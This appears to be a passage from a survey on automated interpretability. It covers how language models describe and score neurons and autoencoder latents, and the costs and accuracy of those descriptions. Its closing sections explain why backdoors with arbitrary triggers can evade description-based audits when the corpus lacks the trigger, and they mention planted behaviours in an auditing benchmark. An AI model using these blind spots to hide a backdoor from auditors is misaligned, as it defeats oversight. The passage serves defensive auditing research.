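Suppose a neuron responds to cats, and the first description is "animals".

| | The | cat | chased | a | mouse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
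| Predicted from "animals" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Predicted from "cats" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The mistake about the mouse lowers the score, and correcting the description raises it to 1, the maximum. But the score depends as much on the passages as on the description. If the neuron also responded to the word "invoice", the score would still be 1, because that word isn't in the passage.

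In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. People also wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each description of a neuron as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. Under this test, even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

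### Describing latents by the million

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues made the procedure cheap enough for large autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe each latent from 40 short passages. They put the cost at $200 per million latents, so describing all 34 million latents of the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $6,700.

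Checking a description costs more than writing it, whether people or models do the work. Predicting an activation for every token is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues devised simpler tests. The table gives their estimated costs with Llama as the scorer and 100 passages per latent. The last column shows how well each score agreed with people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Test | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
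|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the description | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judges whether a passage as a whole fits the description | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the passage and the description are | $50 | 0.32 |

Describing 100,000 latents costs $20, and testing the descriptions with either fuzzing or detection costs about 30 times as much. Small projects can pay far more per latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) spent about $50 running the same pipeline on 540 latents, including $45 on scoring.

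The descriptions were moderately accurate. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, the median accuracy was 76 per cent for fuzzing and 74 per cent for detection, compared with 51 per cent for descriptions assigned at random. Descriptions that people wrote for 100 latents scored no better on these two tests (75 and 74 per cent), though they scored somewhat better on simulation. For latents of this kind, then, using a model instead of a human reader reduces accuracy only a little. Descriptions of neurons were much less accurate, scoring 54 to 62 per cent on fuzzing.

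Even these figures may be too high, because the non-activating passages were random. Most latents are active in less than 0.1 per cent of text, so a random passage seldom contains anything close to what activates them. If a latent responds only to river banks, the description "the word *bank*" will score well unless the test includes a passage about a financial bank. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

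### Imitating human answers about images

The program that Zimmermann and colleagues used to score 835 vision models doesn't write descriptions. It takes the forced-choice test in place of a person. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two queries, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a query and a set of references, according to a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. The estimated probability of a right answer is

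$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of queries.

The machine scores agree closely with human scores. Across the conditions of the earlier nine-model study, the correlation between machine and human averages was 0.98. For single units it was 0.80, and random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. To test predictions made in advance, the researchers selected the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with the highest and lowest machine scores, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest, with a correlation of 0.85.

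Replacing people with a program that imitates them so well leaves the weaknesses of the test in place. Suppose the strongly activating references are uninformative, so that both queries have a similarity of 0.3 to them. If the similarities to the weakly activating references are 0.3 for $q^+$ and 0.5 for $q^-$, the bracket equals 0.2 and the program still favours the right answer. People used the same elimination strategy to reach 60 per cent in the control experiment by Colin and colleagues.

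The measure could help researchers decide which units to examine. The measures in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) could help too. They estimate how clear a unit's examples are, whether they show several things, and how much units duplicate one another. But a low score means that a unit is hard to read, not that it is faulty. A faulty unit could even score high, since a detector for a smiley-face trigger would be very easy to read if the images included smiley faces. A high score also doesn't mean that a unit does anything useful. In a ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues trained, the average score of the units was above chance before training began, peaked after the first of 100 passes through the data, and then fell as the network became more accurate.

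### What a reader of top inputs misses

A model that reads only the strongest exemplars misses the same things as a person who does so. Paulo and colleagues tested this by changing which passages the describing model was given. Given only the top passages, it described one latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given passages from across the range of activations, its description also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider description raised detection accuracy from 74 to 93 per cent.

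Across all the latents tested, the improvement was much smaller. Sampling evenly across the range gave a median fuzzing accuracy of 77 per cent, against 73 for top passages, and a detection accuracy of 74 against 72. Wider samples can also hide a clear pattern. For a latent that responds to food and leftovers, the top passages led to a correct description with 89 per cent accuracy, while the random sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that did little better than chance.

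Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring explanations on only the top passages would hide the advantage of wider samples. The checks in *Scaling Monosemanticity* have a related gap. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a latent's description fitted the text that activated it. This tests whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but not whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. For example, a latent that responds only to spaniels' ears could score 3 with the description "dogs' ears".

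*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) addresses a different limit, that of giving each unit only one description. PRISM takes 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. OpenAI's earlier work had suggested that one GPT-2 neuron might respond to a single thing. PRISM's descriptions of the same neuron include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

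To check each description, a language model wrote new texts to fit it. The description's score is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does.

| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Even wrong descriptions score fairly well when the best of five is chosen, so the relevant gain is from 0.65 to 0.85. The average shows that many of the five fit only loosely. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports better descriptions than two earlier methods, but taking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage over a method that offers only one. PRISM also leaves out everything below the top 1 per cent, and its passages come from a single web corpus, even though BERT's neurons seemed to change their meaning from one corpus to another.

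### Describing what a unit does to the output

Some units are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two ways of getting at such effects. One amplifies the unit while the model reads a few random texts, and records which next tokens become more likely. The other needs no text at all. It multiplies the unit's direction $v$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token,

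$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. A language model then turns the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens into a description.

One latent shows why an explanation should cover both its inputs and its effect. It activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war. Together, these descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

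The researchers tested descriptions against both the unit's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, a judge had to pick which of three sets of texts came from a model with this unit amplified, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

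Descriptions based on top inputs did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 per cent. Knowing a unit's effect is therefore not a good substitute for knowing its inputs when predicting activations. For Gemma 2, combining the two kinds of evidence improved results on both tests by 6 to 10 per cent over the best single method. For neurons in a Llama model, however, a method that writes several descriptions from top inputs and keeps the one that best predicts activations still did best on the input test.

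The input test is easy to pass because a description only has to be right on average across five sentences of each kind. The gains therefore show that combined descriptions are badly wrong less often, but not that they predict activations precisely.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It feeds a blank white image to a vision model connected to a language model, turns on one autoencoder latent, and prompts the language model to describe the image. Like synthesis, this needs no photographs that contain the feature. But the language model may report a familiar object in place of an unfamiliar pattern, as FEUD did when it described an elephant-skin style as a plate of food.

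### Agents that run their own tests

The methods so far mostly follow a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent is a language model that chooses its next step based on what it finds. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps several competing descriptions of a unit. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model being studied, and scores the description on seven measures. It then revises the weakest points, usually for up to five rounds.

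Matched controls are the main advance over random passages. For the river-bank latent, an agent could write one sentence about a river bank and a nearly identical one about a savings bank. Comparing the latent's activations on the two would show that the explanation "the word *bank*" is too broad. *From Input to Output* goes further by having its agent keep three linked hypotheses about what activates a latent, what the latent does to the output, and how the two are related. The agent can change the context around a word or intervene on the latent, and it saves successful strategies for use on other latents.

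OpenAI found in 2023 that description scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on the results. But an agent can test only the alternatives it generates. It would try "savings bank" because the contrast is obvious, but would have no reason to try an attacker's password. If its first hypotheses come from the top exemplars, those exemplars also influence which alternatives it considers.

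### Images reconstructed after changing a latent

Two features that share the same pixels, like the colour and the texture of fur, are hard to separate with photographs and heatmaps. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tried to separate them by changing one latent at a time and turning the result back into an image. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers, $h_p$. To multiply latent $k$'s activation $z_{p,k}$ by $\gamma$, they compute

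$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the latent's direction. They do this only in the patches where the latent is most active, and a separate network then draws the image that corresponds to the altered numbers. For one latent, the top photographs showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the cause could also have been the tail's position or the fact that the birds were flying. Turning the latent up made the tail whiter, which pointed to colour.

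To test whether such images help, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra two new photographs and an explanation of a latent, and asked which photograph activated the latent more. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but differed greatly in activation. Each result in the table covers 1,000 latents with five pairs per latent, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. "Top" and "bottom" are images with high and low activations, and "changed" means the reconstructions made with the latent turned down and up.

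| Photographs | Vision model | Written description | Top | Top and changed | Top and bottom | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (NABirds) | DINOv3 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| | SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| Birds (CUB) | DINOv3 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| | SigLIP 2 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars | DINOv3 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
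| | SigLIP 2 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet | DINOv3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| | SigLIP 2 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Adding the reconstructions to the top and bottom images raised accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but by only one percentage point on average. Adding ordinary bottom images to the top ones raised it by five points. The most useful addition was therefore also the easiest to produce, and it needs no new network. Some of that gain may come from elimination, although the two photographs in each pair look so alike that elimination can help less than it could in the human experiments.

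When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the vision model, the latent's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64 per cent of the time, so a reader may see a change that has little to do with the latent.

Written descriptions lost much of the information. In a smaller test with 200 latents, adding reconstructions to the top and bottom images raised accuracy from 69.4 to 72.9 per cent when GPT-5.6-Terra was given the images. When it was given only a sentence based on the same images, adding reconstructions left accuracy almost unchanged, at 67.1 per cent compared with 67.3 per cent without them. This matters for audits because a searchable list of a network's units consists of sentences.

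### Automatic reading and unknown faults

Predicting activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reveal faults. Gu and colleagues, for example, left out latents with more than 20 per cent of their activation on the background, because they wanted to study features of the birds and cars. An auditor who suspects that a classifier uses grass to recognise cows would want to start with latents like these.

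In the audit of chest X-ray classifiers, Claude Opus 5.5 picked out latents for chest drains as likely spurious cues, but the researchers already knew of this fault because they had built the link between drains and collapsed lung into the training data. The agent in *AuditBench* also investigated planted behaviours, although it had to find out what they were.

A backdoor is harder for such a pipeline to detect than a chest drain, which appears in many X-rays. If the corpus lacks the trigger, the describing model is never shown it, and a score based on the same corpus cannot reveal the omission. Which latents seem inactive also depends heavily on the corpus. In one autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent were never active in a sample of ten million tokens from one collection, but only 1 per cent were inactive when they used text closer to the model's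 training data.

Describing outputs can avoid this problem, since it doesn't require an input that activates the latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such descriptions to find inputs for latents of Gemma 2 that had seemed dead. Finding inputs this way should work best when a latent's inputs and effects are related, as with business rivalry and trade wars. In a backdoor the link is arbitrary. For the classifier that outputs "cicada" when it is shown a fork, a description of the output might reveal the cicada but would give no hint of the fork.

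A description that sounds dangerous doesn't prove that the model is faulty. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and to backdoors in code, but warn against reading too much into their existence, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.
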